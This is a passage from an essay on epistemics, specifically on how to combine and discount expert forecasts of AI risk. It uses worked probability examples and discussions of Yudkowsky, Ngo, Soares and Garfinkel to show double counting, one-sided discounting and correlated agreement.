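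People also double count when they can't tell what sort of number they have been given. *In defence of epistemic modesty* separates the probability someone reaches by their own lights from the one they hold after allowing for what other people think. A person might be at 80% by their own lights and at 60% all things considered. If they publish the 60%, and a reader then averages it with the opinions of the same colleagues, those opinions are counted twice. Publishing the 80% is more helpful, but it makes the person look overconfident beside others who have adjusted towards the consensus without saying so. Some of Yudkowsky's most extreme figures may be closer to the first sort of number. According to Ngo, figures like 99.99% are conditional on there being no "miracles", meaning that none of Yudkowsky's claims turns out to be too pessimistic, and Ngo guessed that his overall figure was around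 95%. Ngo thought that quoting the conditional figures was a very bad habit. Still, a number that is conditional on the argument being sound can be used as the first term of the formula, and the reader can then apply the discount.

A discount that applies to only one side can distort the result more than any single miss. Suppose a reader trusts two people equally, one who puts the risk at 50% and one who puts it at 1%, and so settles on about 25%. She reads a list of the first person's failed predictions, decides to trust the second person three times as much, and drops to 13%. If she had also read a list of the second person's failures, and it was just as bad, she would have gone back to equal weights and to 25%. (She should then trust both of them less and rely more on her fallback, which could move the number in either direction.)

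Misses by sceptics raise the risk estimate through the same formula. Suppose a sceptic's argument makes the risk 0.1% if it is sound, with the same 5% fallback and the same chances of soundness as in the worked example. The reader starts at 3.0%. After three independent misses by the sceptic, her estimate should rise to about 3.9%, a small change in percentage points but a 30% increase in the estimated risk. The formula also limits how far a reassuring argument can lower the estimate. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (Alexander 2010) argues that an argument you trust 99% can lower a probability by a factor of a hundred at most, however tiny the number it arrives at. If you trust a sceptic's argument 80%, it can cut your estimate to no less than a fifth of the fallback.

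Agreement among people who learned from one another is much weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a reader starts at 5%, and hearing that one expert is worried should triple the odds. Five experts who reached their opinions independently should multiply the odds by 243 and bring her to 93%, but five who all got the idea from the same book should bring her only to about 14%. Most real groups are somewhere in between. In the discussion of Garfinkel's post, someone argued that readers should pay attention to Nate Soares, who came to the subject much later than Yudkowsky and reached about the same view. Someone else replied that Soares would hardly have become director of MIRI if he hadn't. His agreement is evidence only to the extent that he would have disagreed if the arguments had been bad. Similarly, ten critical articles that all cite Garfinkel's list provide no more evidence than the list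 itself.

A forecast doesn't become false because an unreliable person made it. In *Reversed stupidity is not intelligence*, Yudkowsky points out that there are very many ways to be wrong, so you can't find the truth by negating a bad argument. *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information* qualifies this. Suppose one Mormon archaeologist announces evidence that Native Americans are descended from ancient Israelites, and another announces evidence that Zulus are descended from Australian Aborigines. The claims sound equally odd, but the second deserves more attention, because Mormons have a religious reason to believe the first whether or not it is true. Learning that people have bad reasons for a claim can cancel the support their endorsement gave it, but it can't make the claim less likely than it was before they endorsed it.

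Readers of that essay noticed exceptions, such as a compulsive liar, whose statements really are evidence for the opposite. But being wrong most of the time isn't enough to make someone's forecasts evidence for the opposite. Suppose someone forecasts surprising events, the sort that happen 10% of the time, and 30% of those forecasts come true. Most of their forecasts are wrong, yet an event is three times as likely when they predict it. A failed search for evidence can also justify going below the starting probability. If many people have spent years looking for evidence of some danger and found very little, the danger is probably less likely than it first seemed. That inference would be just as strong if they all had excellent forecasting records.
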